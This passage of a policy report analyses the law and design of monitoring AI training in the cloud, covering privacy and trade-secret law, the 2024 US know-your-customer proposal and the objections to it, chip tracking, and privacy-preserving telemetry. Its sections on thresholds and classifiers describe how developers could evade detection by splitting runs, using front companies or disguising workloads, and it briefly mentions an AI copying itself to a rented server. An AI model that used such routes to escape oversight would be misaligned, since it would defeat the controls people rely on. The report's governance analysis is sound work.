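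According to EFF, which represented the people who sued, the electricity utility in Sacramento, California, worked with police for more than a decade to search detailed smart-meter data for signs of cannabis growing, without suspecting anyone in particular. EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al* describes police requests that covered entire zip codes.

The Sacramento County Superior Court (2026) granted the petition in part and denied it in part in November 2025, then entered judgment in January 2026. EFF reports that the judge ordered an end to the program because it violated a California privacy statute that bars disclosure of residents' electricity data, with narrow exceptions. The trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. A customer also could not use the statute against a cloud provider that disclosed chip readings, because a cloud provider is not an electricity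 utility.

These cases are hard to apply to data centers, because the Fourth Amendment protects the home most strongly. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed environmental officials to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant, and in *Kyllo* it distinguished *Dow* because an industrial site lacks the sanctity of a home. Measuring heat from the roof of a data center would probably be closer to *Dow* than to *Kyllo*. But the Court in *Dow* also said that a device that could penetrate walls and record discussions of trade secrets would raise much more serious questions. A developer could argue that a probe that reveals its model's design is similar to such a device.

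Businesses have some protection against government demands for their records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand. The Court held that hotels must have a chance to seek review by a neutral decision-maker before they are penalized for refusing. The hotels did not challenge the requirement to keep the registers. A law that gave inspectors immediate access to a cloud provider's logs would need a similar safeguard unless it fell under an exception, such as the one for closely regulated industries. The right in *Patel* belonged to the hotels, not their guests, so a cloud customer might depend on its provider to object.

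### Keeping trade secrets secret

For a company that trains models, trade-secret law may matter more than privacy law. Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The size of an unreleased model could qualify. A developer does not lose protection merely by renting servers, but it should have the provider agree to confidentiality and limit who can see monitoring data that could reveal its secrets.

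Trade-secret law forbids acquiring a secret by improper means, but reverse engineering and other lawful means don't count as improper. If a contract lets a provider collect and study network traffic for any purpose, and the provider's engineers use that traffic to work out how a customer divides its model, the customer may struggle to show that the engineers did anything improper. A clause that protects only "content" leaves this gap, so the contract should also protect telemetry and anything the provider infers from it.

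A government that receives trade secrets may disclose them or use them to benefit a competitor. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it does either. The case concerned health and safety data that Monsanto had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency to register pesticides, and the result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as a trade secret, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking of property. After 1978, the statute allowed wider use and disclosure, and Monsanto could not reasonably expect secrecy beyond its terms.

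The assurances in a law on AI monitoring could therefore create or weaken a developer's claim. A promise that an agency would use training records only to check compliance would support a claim if the agency later gave them to a rival. If the law announced in advance that the agency would publish the records, the claim would be much harder to make, though a developer could argue that it had no real choice but to submit them. *Monsanto* also provides only for compensation after the loss, and does not let a company block disclosure that the law authorizes.

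The public could also request the records under the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts confidential commercial information. Courts used to require proof that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), which involved a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount each store received from the federal food-stamp program. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

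A report on an unreleased model's training run should meet that test if the agency promises confidentiality. Routine telemetry is less certain to qualify because the cloud industry currently treats it as "non-confidential". Providers and customers that want the exemption to cover telemetry should treat it as confidential before a government collects it. The exemption concerns release to the public, so it does not prevent one agency from sharing the records with another.

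### European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Breyer* (2016) that a dynamic IP address can be personal data for a website operator that has legal means of identifying the user. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), it held that data stripped of names may be personal for an organization that can restore the names but not for a recipient that cannot. A provider that removed account names from telemetry before sending it to a regulator would therefore still have to follow the GDPR, even if the regulator did not.

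The GDPR's minimization rule requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for its purpose. A provider that collects login times to secure accounts could reuse them to look for unauthorized AI training only if it showed that the new purpose is compatible with the old one or found a separate legal basis. It must also delete or anonymize personal data it no longer needs. CDT argues that the retention period in the 2024 US proposal, two years after a customer closed or last used an account, was inconsistent with these requirements.

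A provider with a European customer cannot rely on a US reporting law as a "legal obligation" under the GDPR, because that basis requires a law of the EU or a member state. The provider would need another legal basis, such as its own legitimate interests, and would also have to follow the GDPR's rules on sending data abroad. Computer Weekly notes that the EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down data-sharing arrangements with the United States because of American surveillance law. Allison and Triolo warned that US reporting rules could give privacy campaigners another reason to challenge data transfers to the United States.

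The GDPR protects people, not companies, so readings from a large developer's cluster may fall outside it. The EU's Data Act partly fills this gap by requiring cloud providers to take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when access would conflict with EU or member-state law. The EU's trade secrets directive, like US law, protects information only if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, but the directive does not override laws that require companies to disclose information to public authorities.

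The EU's AI Act places the reporting duty on the developer. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model meets the threshold for systemic risk, which the Act presumes it does if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must also document the model's architecture, number of parameters and training compute, and give this information to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission can therefore ask developers for several of the facts that an observer might try to infer from telemetry.

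Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code they obtain under the Act. They may request only data that is strictly necessary and must delete it when they no longer need it. These rules protect developers better than the EU's secrecy rule for data-center energy figures. But Article 78 binds the authorities and others involved in applying the Act, and doesn't govern what a cloud provider may do with telemetry it collected for its own purposes.

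### State laws on a right to compute

Montana's Right to Compute Act, enacted in April 2025, limits the state's power to regulate computing. Any government action that restricts people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes, and so infringes their rights to property and free expression, must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. US courts apply a similar test to laws that restrict fundamental rights, and governments often fail it. Legislators in other states, including New Hampshire and Ohio, have introduced similar measures.

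The Act would matter most if Montana or one of its cities ordered a provider to refuse or suspend customers whose workloads looked suspicious. A classifier that wrongly flagged many permitted workloads would be hard to defend as narrowly tailored. A duty to keep records fits the Act's wording less well, because the customer could still use the hardware. A customer might argue, though, that the fear of surveillance restricts that use.

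The Act does not stop a private provider from monitoring its own machines or enforcing its contracts. Montana also could not use it to block a valid federal law, because federal law overrides conflicting state law. In practice, the Act makes differing state monitoring rules less likely and leaves the main decisions to Congress and the providers.

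## Objections from customers, industry and civil-liberties groups

The companies and people whom cloud monitoring would affect have seldom had an official proposal to respond to. The main exception is a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, which would have required cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report some of those customers' AI training. The department received 522 comments, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Many objections concern identity records, but some apply equally to telemetry.

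### What the Commerce Department proposed

The proposal, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), combined two executive orders with different aims. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers for an attack and moving on before investigators could identify them. President Biden's order of October 2023 added AI training. The proposal covered US companies that rent out basic computing resources, known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and foreign companies that resell those resources.

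Each provider would have needed a know-your-customer (KYC) program that recorded every foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, along with the IP address and time of each visit to the account. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify anyone who owned or controlled at least 25% of it.

The duty to report AI training applied when a provider knew that a foreign customer's work could produce a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". A provider counted as knowing if it was aware of a high probability of this, so it could not wait until it was certain. The department left the technical definition of such a model for later. Violations could have led to fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

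The rule has been proposed but not enacted, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The AI reports lost their original basis when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. He did not then revoke his own 2021 order, so the government could revive the identity checks without the reports.

### Identity documents and stored records

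The rule was meant for foreign customers, but a provider has to check every customer to find out who is foreign. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, points out that a foreign customer could otherwise claim to be American.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) said that Americans could not rely on a driver's license, because foreign visitors can get one, and would have to show a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate. Providers would have to prove to auditors that they had checked these documents, so many would keep copies. CDT was especially worried about journalists, dissidents and business people who often travel abroad. It asked the department to require providers to destroy the documents promptly after checking them.

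Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) raises the same concern about foreign customers. The group, whose members include technology companies and human-rights organizations, expects that governments would demand the stored records and hackers would try to steal them. It fears harm to civil-society organizations around the world. For example, if an exiled newspaper rented an American server, the log of its editor's visits would help her government find out where she lives.

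The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud companies, web hosts and domain registrars, argued that the definition of a covered service was so loose that people might have to prove their identity to start a blog or store family photographs online. This is the broadest reading of the rule, and the coalition said it trusted that the department did not intend it. But a small company facing criminal penalties would have good reason to err on the side of checking too many customers.

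Heim and Egan (2023) make the best case for a narrower scheme in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. They wrote it a month before the proposal, in response to a question about export controls rather than to these critics. They would require identity checks only for customers whose use of AI chips approaches the amount needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours, as it already does for billing, and issue warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access.

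With that threshold, the AI rules would never require an exiled newspaper or a student to show a passport. The few customers above it are large companies that already negotiate contracts with their providers and have little anonymity to lose. For AI training, the threshold therefore addresses most of the concerns CDT and the Global Network Initiative raise about vulnerable people.

It cannot serve the purpose of the 2021 order, however, because a hacker may need only one cheap server. Identity checks meant to find hackers have to cover small customers too. The US Chamber of Commerce and BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, asked the department to write separate rules for the two purposes. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, advised going ahead with only the identity checks for the time being, which would have postponed the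 reports on AI training but kept the part of the rule that affects the most people.

### Cost, evasion and lost trust

The Commerce Department estimated that checking a customer would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition compares this with a 2022 survey of banks, in which one review cost between $500 and $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. One of its members estimated that a smaller provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program. The comparison with banks probably exaggerates the cost, because Fenergo, which did the survey, sells software for such reviews, and a bank has to find out more about a client than a web host would. Still, $39 seems low for a check that might involve tracing a foreign company's owners in another language.

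The expense matters much less if checks apply only above a high threshold. Even a $4,500 review would add less than 0.005% to the bill of a customer spending $100 million on training. Heim and Egan acknowledge that KYC and related rules cost financial companies in the United States and Canada an estimated $56.7 billion in 2022, but banks must check every customer.

Critics also doubted that the checks would catch anyone. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that the program relied on criminals to tell the truth about their identity and location. ITIF gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who used valid accounts and stayed inside some victims' systems for at least five years. The coalition quotes a committee that advises the president on telecommunications security, which wrote in 2023 that collecting identity information would be unlikely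 to reduce abuse of American servers by foreign hackers.

This argument is strong for hacking but weaker for large-scale training. Voci cites a finding that in 2023 intruders took an average of 62 minutes to spread beyond the first computer they broke into. A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and someone has to pay for them. A front company could sign the contract, so Heim and Egan would also have providers ask for the names of its owners and key staff. But the company could not finish the run and disappear within an hour. Identity checks would do little against an AI system running on a stolen account, because the provider's records would correctly describe the account's owner.

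The objection that monitoring would damage foreign customers' trust is harder to answer. ITIF warns that the reporting duty could become "the CLOUD Act of AI reporting". It says France already uses fear of the CLOUD Act's reach abroad to justify rules that effectively stop US cloud companies from earning France's "trusted" label. Voci asked the department to limit identity checks to customers from countries of concern, or at least to exempt customers from allied countries.

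Heim and Egan share part of this worry. They write that if the United States acted alone, developers might move to providers in countries with fewer rules, and American companies might transfer their overseas data centers to foreign owners. They recommend agreeing on a common scheme with countries that have many data centers, such as Britain, Japan and Singapore. This would leave customers with fewer places to move their work, but it would not reassure a European company that objects to the US government knowing anything about its work.

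### Can a provider know what its customers are doing?

Commenters in 2024 wrote much less about telemetry than about identity documents such as passports, partly because the industry denied that providers could monitor workloads. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition stated that providers "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads". This was an overstatement even then. Providers that rent out AI chips count the hours of use for billing, and researchers had already built workload classifiers for research clusters. Rahman and Tajdari have since detected training from nine ordinary GPU counters, though only on single servers.

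BSA claims more narrowly that providers lack the technical ability to tell what customers are using large amounts of compute for. This claim has held up better, because a classifier may recognize training but cannot identify the model's purpose.

The rule required a judgment of this second kind because it defined the models of concern partly by whether they could help with disinformation or "social engineering", which means tricking people into giving up information or access. CDT observes that almost any model that generates text could do that. Providers could not have worked out which customers to report from power or memory use, so the coalition had good reason to call the standard unworkable. It feared that providers would have to report every foreign customer who used AI.

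Both trade groups wanted customers to supply the information themselves. The coalition would let customers certify whether their models meet the government's definition, and providers could rely on those certificates. BSA would have foreign customers report directly to the US government when they use enough compute for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and the provider would only check that they had done so. This also avoids most of the conflict with the Stored Communications Act.

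BSA supports the same threshold as Heim and Egan, and neither would have providers inspect code or data. They differ mainly on whether anyone should check what customers report. A developer that wants to hide a training run can sign a false certificate, but a provider that compares certificates with its bills would at least notice a customer who rented 60,000 chips for three months and reported nothing. The provider would need other evidence only if the customer said the chips were running a chatbot rather than training a model.

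At that point, Heim and Egan's assurances about privacy become weaker. They argue that controls based on billing data involve no privacy trade-off because providers already collect the data. But the government does not have it, and months of bills can reveal much about a company's business. In an appendix, they suggest that providers could also distinguish training from other work by network traffic and the kinds of small programs running on the chips. Jiang and colleagues have since shown that network traffic can reveal how a customer divides its model.

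ITIF adds that cloud companies do not want to become "intermediaries that monitor and report" on how customers use their services. US officials had mentioned banks' reports of suspicious transactions as a model. ITIF replies that a bank sees the content of a transaction, but a cloud provider generally does not see its customers' content. A provider might report only that a classifier had found a pattern typical of training. Letting providers read customers' content to improve these reports would create a much larger privacy problem, so the reports would need a higher standard of evidence than banks use.

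| Objection | Who raised it | Does it apply to identity records? | Does it apply to telemetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and thieves would want the stored data | CDT, Global Network Initiative | Yes | Yes, especially if the provider links readings to accounts |
| Americans would have to show documents | CDT, ITIF | Yes | No |
| Criminals would lie | Voci, ITIF | Yes | Less, though a customer may disguise a workload |
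| Small providers could not afford it | Internet Infrastructure Coalition, Voci | Yes, without a high threshold | Partly, because staff must investigate flagged workloads |
| Foreign customers would leave | ITIF, Voci | Yes | Yes, perhaps more |
| Providers cannot tell what a workload is for | BSA, Internet Infrastructure Coalition | No | Yes |

### Monitoring built into the chip

A cloud customer can at least choose a provider and read its terms, but a monitor built into a chip would go wherever the chip went, including to companies that own their hardware. American lawmakers became interested in building monitors into chips because of smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location, and to tell the government if they learned that a chip had ended up somewhere it should not be.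 Location verification is much less intrusive than workload classification, because knowing which country a chip is in reveals nothing about the model it is training.

American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in chips alarmed China. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator cited those calls when it summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a back door, meaning a hidden way for an outsider to gain access. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese buyers to comply with US export limits. The regulator did not publish evidence that the chip had tracking features.

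Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded a few days later with a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argues that a hidden control in a chip is a weakness that hackers would eventually find, however good the intentions behind it. His example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device the US government promoted in the 1990s. It gave the authorities a way to decode messages and turned out to have security flaws. Reber rejects a comparison with the feature that finds or erases a lost phone, because the owner chooses whether to use it.

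Reber's argument works best against a kill switch, which would let anyone who gained control of it shut down hospitals' and banks' computers as well as smugglers'. It is weaker against a chip that can report its location but cannot accept outside commands, because a flaw in such a chip might leak information but would do less damage. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in reassuring Chinese buyers. That interest may have grown since January 2026, when the US government began to consider applications to export certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

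In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that data-center operators can choose to install. It sends readings such as power draw and chip utilization to an online service that Nvidia runs, so operators can find overheating or faulty chips. Nvidia said the software can only read information and cannot control the hardware, and that it would publish the code for the part customers install. This fits Reber's distinction between optional software and a hidden control.

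The operator's consent removes much of the objection to surveillance, but it also makes the software unsuitable for enforcement, because a company hiding a training run would not install it. The operator may also be a cloud provider, whose customers did not make the choice. Both Nvidia and the provider could then hold readings from those customers' workloads, and a government could request them from either company.

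### Customers' reactions to data retention for Fable

A dispute in 2026 gives some evidence of what customers do when a provider retains their data, in addition to what organizations say they would dislike in comments on a proposed rule. In June, Anthropic changed the policy for Fable, its flagship model, so that it could retain customers' data, which it says it does only to make sure nobody is misusing the model. Tom's Hardware, relaying The Information's reporting, describes how several large companies responded.

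A large US utility canceled a test of whether Fable could run its core power infrastructure. Anthropic would not make an irrevocable promise to retain none of the utility's data. Nvidia still uses Fable, but only for tasks that do not involve sensitive information, and uses its own AI for the rest. The drug company Novo Nordisk still uses Anthropic's Claude for some tasks but forbids employees to let it use proprietary data. Northrop Grumman, which makes aircraft and weapons, runs open models on its own servers, which are not connected to outside networks.

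These are a few companies, and journalists looking for dissatisfied customers will find them more easily than satisfied ones. Fable's policy also concerns content, which most customers guard far more closely than power readings. The case therefore cannot show how many companies would leave a provider that used telemetry to classify their workloads.

Customers may move only their most sensitive work to their own machines instead of leaving the provider altogether. The provider would then mostly be monitoring routine work. This weakens monitoring for misuse of a hosted model, because someone planning misuse can do the same if an open model is good enough. It matters less for frontier training, because a developer that needs tens of thousands of chips can't simply buy a few servers, although it might build its own data center or choose a provider that advertises being unable to see customers'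 workloads.

The utility had reason to demand an irrevocable promise, because Anthropic had just changed its policy and might do so again after the utility had built its operations around the model. Cloud customers are in a similar position when a provider can change its agreement by posting a new version online. A provider that wants customers to accept limited monitoring could promise, for the length of a contract, not to collect more detailed readings or use the data it collects for new purposes.

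### From rare dangers to ordinary policing

Civil-liberties groups often object that a government will use a surveillance system for more than its original purpose. This is called function creep. They fear that a system built to find a dangerous AI training run would later help find tax evaders, copyright infringers or political opponents.

The history of the Commerce Department's proposal lends the argument some support. The program was conceived in 2021 to identify hackers, but it acquired a second purpose, monitoring AI training, before it had begun. When the department first asked for comments in 2021, many commenters also wanted the rule to help police obtain data from domain-name companies, because European privacy law had made that data harder to get (Bureau of Industry and Security). The Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios and campaigns against piracy, argued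 for a definition that would cover web hosting, domain registration, online advertising and payment processors, according to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition.

The department resisted some of these groups' pressure to expand the rule. It excluded domain registration but included proxy services and networks that store copies of websites close to their users.

Clearer examples exist outside cloud computing, such as the Sacramento utility's searches of smart-meter data for the police. In 2020, Singapore's government assured residents that it would use data from TraceTogether, its Covid-19 contact-tracing program, only for that purpose. In January 2021 it disclosed that police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. After public criticism, parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

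A fixed threshold can also widen a monitoring system without anyone deciding to do so. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s. The government did not raise that figure for inflation for more than fifty years, so the rule came to cover much smaller sums in real terms. A fixed computing threshold would have a similar effect. Heim and Egan expected the compute used for training to double every six to twelve months. At that rate, a developer whose largest run is a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about 20 to 40 months.

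Supporters and critics disagree partly about whether flexibility is an advantage. Heim and Egan recommend cloud controls because a government can tighten them quickly as risks change. They also want providers to report every six months how much compute customers in each region use below the threshold, and to share information about customers approaching it. This is reasonable, since a developer might split a large run among several providers. But a critic could cite the same features as evidence that the scheme would extend beyond a few frontier companies.

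How easily a monitoring system could be extended to other uses depends on what it collects. Identity records carry the greatest risk, because police could use names, payment details and IP addresses in almost any investigation. Network logs are nearly as useful to them. Police could learn little about piracy or drug dealing from GPU counters, although a government could use them to look for unlicensed cryptocurrency mining or to enforce limits on electricity use. A classifier that uses nine counters poses little threat to dissidents unless the provider attaches its results to a detailed customer file. Memory scanning is much more adaptable, because the provider can add new items to the list of things it searches for.

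The argument therefore justifies safeguards and counts heavily against broad identity records, but it doesn't rule out every kind of monitoring. A promise in a policy document is the weakest safeguard, as Singapore's experience shows. People could enforce a law that barred other uses of the data and barred prosecutors from relying on data obtained in breach of it, though a later legislature could amend that law. Data that the provider never collected or has already deleted is safer still. Heim and Egan's regional totals are a modest example, because an agency that receives only totals has no list of customers to search.

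The Commerce Department planned to use "interpretive rules", which it could revise as technology changed, to define the AI models that providers had to report. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that this would let the department change companies' legal duties without first asking for public comment. The same objection would apply to an agency that could lower a telemetry threshold or add a new kind of reading on its own authority. Requiring public notice and comment would be another useful safeguard, though it would slow the government's response to a new risk by some months. An emergency power that expires unless the agency completes that process would allow a faster response without permanently expanding monitoring.

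## Collecting less and limiting who sees it

A provider doesn't need special hardware to reduce what monitoring exposes. It can limit which customers it watches, what it reads and how often, where it processes the readings, what it sends outside the company, who may see the results, and how long it keeps them. Most of these limits make training harder to detect, though often not by much.

### Watching only the largest customers

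A provider knows from its own bookings which customers have enough chips to train a frontier model, so it can set a compute threshold and monitor only the customers above it. Customers below the threshold then reveal only what billing and maintenance already expose. Exempting a student or a small company in this way protects them better than any later step.

A provider that monitored only workloads above a size threshold would miss small training runs, an intruder using a few stolen GPUs, and an AI system that had copied itself to a rented server. A threshold is therefore of little use except for rules about large-scale training.

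Developers could also try to stay below the threshold by dividing a run among providers. Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold makes this difficult. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's largest runs, a developer would have to split the next generation's run among more than ten providers, and few providers have enough capacity. This assumes the developer wants the full tenfold increase. A run only 50% above the threshold could be split between two providers.

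Providers can partly close this gap by looking at how many chips a customer rents at once. Suppose a developer rents 60,000 H100 chips for 30 days from each of three providers in turn, moving the partly trained model each time. Each provider supplies only a third of the run's 10²⁶ operations but can see that the customer has enough chips to finish the run in 90 days. A threshold based on cluster size would flag this developer, though it would also cover customers who need a huge cluster for only a week.

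### Declaring a workload and checking it

For customers above the threshold, Heim and colleagues outline a procedure that combines customers' own declarations with automatic checks:

1. The provider lists the hardware setups it offers that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed. Providers tend to specialize, so the list may be short.
2. It collects telemetry from known workloads on each of these setups.
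3. It uses these recordings to set thresholds or train a classifier, and tests the result.
4. It verifies the identity of each customer who uses or wants a listed setup, and asks what the customer intends to run. Software compares the telemetry with this declaration, and the provider investigates further mainly when the classifier is unsure.

A customer's declaration of its workload limits exposure because the provider only has to check that the workload matches it. "Inference until December" or "training, below 10²⁶ operations" is enough. A declaration that included the model's size and design would give the provider the information customers want to protect.

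Collecting recordings to train a workload classifier can itself expose customers. A provider that records its customers' jobs accumulates traces from their models. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers with similar hardware could cooperate on larger datasets, which might spread those traces among competitors. A provider can avoid this by recording only its own test jobs, but the classifier may then be less accurate, because test jobs tend to use more uniform software and data than customers' jobs do.

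A classifier can also be wrong when its confidence score is high. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected only about 43% of training when the disguise was hardest to detect, and a customer whose disguise worked well might not be examined further. Randomly checking some workloads that appear to match their declarations would help, but it would also mean examining a few innocent customers more closely.

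When a workload does not match, the provider can first ask the customer why. Banks ask clients to explain unusual transactions, and Heim and colleagues suggest that providers do the same. The customer may have updated its software. If the explanation is unconvincing, the provider could temporarily collect more detailed readings for that customer. But asking also warns a dishonest customer, who can then stop or move the work.

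### What business records can establish

A provider can check the records it keeps to run its business before it reads any telemetry. An inquiry by Microsoft in 2025 gives some idea of what a provider can learn from them.

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported claims that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, identifies the unit as Unit 8200. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this use. Nine days after the article, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consulting firm.

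Smith (2025), *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, is a message to employees dated 25 September in which the company's president said Microsoft had never accessed the Israeli defense ministry's content. The reviewers had examined records including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence that supported parts of The Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

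Business records can thus show which services a customer used, how much and where. Storage figures cannot show that the stored files are phone calls, and Smith acknowledges that some of The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft was investigating an outside accusation, and might not have begun its inquiry without one. Some of the evidence may also have come from employees' emails, which can reveal far more about a customer than a bill.

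Business records are better suited to rules on large-scale training, because bills directly record how many chips a customer used and for how long. They can be enough to clear most customers without any telemetry.

### Reading less, and less often

If business records don't settle the question, the provider can use the least revealing signal that would. GPU counters may be enough to check whether a customer is training at all. To check a claim that the customer is training several small models instead of a large one, the provider would probably need some network records. Jiang and colleagues' method starts by grouping GPUs into jobs. A provider could stop there, keeping only the size of each group and never recording the sizes and times of messages, but it would then be less able to notice disguised traffic.

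Reading counters once a second is too slow for attacks that recover a model's weights, but Zhang and colleagues found that it does not reliably hide which program a customer is running. Gargiulo and Kulp describe detection from once-a-second telemetry as reliable when the operator is not trying to evade it, so a provider has little reason to read cooperative customers' counters more often.

The provider also doesn't need to read them continuously. It could take 30 seconds of readings at a random moment in every hour, less than 1% of the time, and collect 720 windows from each chip in a 30-day month. At the error rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, a chip that never trains would produce about 22 flags, and a chip that trains half the time would produce about 367. The provider could easily tell them apart, unless one unusual program caused false flags all month. The provider would miss most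 ten-minute jobs, and would struggle to distinguish a customer who trains for 1% of the month from one who never trains.

### Processing readings on the server

Software on the server can reduce each window of readings to a single result, such as "matches the declaration", and discard the readings themselves. Nobody could then steal the raw readings or analyze them later to estimate the size of the model. However, the provider could not apply a better classifier to old readings or recheck a result that a customer disputed. Keeping the raw readings only for flagged windows would make it possible to recheck disputed flags. A customer who controls the machine running the software could falsify the result unless the chip itself signs it.

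A provider that needs more than a single result can keep a histogram, which counts how many readings fall into each range and discards their order. *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses histograms and would let chipmakers learn how people use GPUs without seeing any one user's readings. Two of the four researchers have ties to Nvidia, which could benefit from such data.

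In one recording, Meta's Llama-3-405B model read prompts in three bursts lasting 3.7, 0.2 and 0.2 seconds. The histogram shows only that the GPUs spent 15.2% of their active time this way. An observer could not tell from it when the requests arrived, so a histogram covering a whole day would hide how a customer's activity varied over that day.

The histogram may still help to identify the customer's model, because peak use of the GPUs' matrix-multiplication units during prompt reading ranged from 11% to 64% across eight language models. Sampling fewer programs does not remove this clue. When McDougall and colleagues sampled one in every 10,000 kernels, or small GPU programs, across 32 GPUs, the resulting histograms differed from complete ones by an average of only 1.12%. Sparse sampling therefore hides the timing of events much better than it hides a program's typical behavior.

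Collecting only histograms may weaken training detection modestly. A provider could still estimate many of the averages and ranges that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses, but would lose the features that depend on rhythm or on how a reading changes over time.

### Adding encrypted readings

Providers can share data in less detail than they hold it. Heim and colleagues suggest giving regulators high-level usage data on request, while detailed records stay confidential unless enforcement or legal proceedings require them. Encryption can also let an outside organization compute totals from many customers' readings without seeing any individual reading.

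In Penrose, the chipmaker publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt data, and keeps a private key that decrypts it. Software on each user's machine encrypts the count in each of a histogram's 128 ranges. It sends the results through Tor, a network that hides the sender's internet address, to an aggregation server run by a separate organization. The server adds up the encrypted counts and sends only the encrypted totals to the chipmaker, which decrypts them.

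The server can add numbers it cannot read because of a property of the Paillier encryption scheme:

Enc(*a*) × Enc(*b*) = Enc(*a* + *b*)

Here Enc(*a*) is the encrypted form of *a*. After multiplying, the server divides by a large public number and keeps the remainder. The scheme works because it puts each count in an exponent, and multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. If one user's histogram has 40 readings in a range and another's has 25, the server multiplies two long, random-looking numbers and gets an encrypted 65, without access to any of the three counts.

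McDougall and colleagues simulated 100,000 GPUs and estimated that one aggregation server could handle them for about six cents per GPU a year. When they sampled one kernel in 10,000 on real Nvidia A100 GPUs, the slowdown averaged 0.045% across 154 applications, though it reached 7% for short-running ones. Sampling one kernel in 1,000 raised the average to 7.55%.

The system relies on the aggregation server's operator and the chipmaker not cooperating, because the chipmaker's private key could decrypt individual histograms as well as totals. Even if they did cooperate, Tor would help hide who sent each histogram. A regulator adapting the design would have to choose two organizations that no single government could easily order to share what they hold.

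McDougall and colleagues considered differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can confidently tell whether a particular person's data is included. They rejected it because, in their experiments, the noise made the detailed distributions of counter readings too inaccurate to be useful. They also thought it unnecessary for a system that already used encryption and Tor.

A regulator that wanted only a national total of training hours could tolerate more noise than a chip designer could, but the noise would have to be large enough to hide the biggest contributor. If one developer used a third of all the chips, hiding its share would make the total nearly useless.

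### What totals can and cannot find

Encrypted totals are a poor way to find a customer who breaks a rule. Suppose 200 customers say they are running only inference, and one of them is secretly training a model. The total number of windows flagged as training might show that someone is training, but not who. With a classifier that wrongly flags about 3% of other work, the total might not show even that. To identify the customer, an investigator would need to trace a histogram to its sender, which Penrose makes hard.

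Totals may also fail to protect a very large customer. Penrose groups histograms by application, using a fingerprint of the kernels each one runs, and its protocol sets no minimum number of users per group. If only one developer runs a training program, the total for that program describes only that developer's work. The chipmaker would not receive the developer's name but might guess it from the amount of computing, since few organizations can use tens of thousands of GPUs at once.

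The same arithmetic could be more useful for detecting training runs split across providers. Heim and colleagues want providers to share information about such runs without exposing their customers' business, and encrypted addition is one possible way to do that. Each provider would encrypt the chip-hours it had rented to a customer, and a server would add the figures for that customer. A regulator could then see the customer's total but not how much each provider had supplied. The method would fail if the customer used a different front company at each provider, so it would depend on good identity checks. It would also give the regulator a list of large customers and their total usage.

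### Who may see the records

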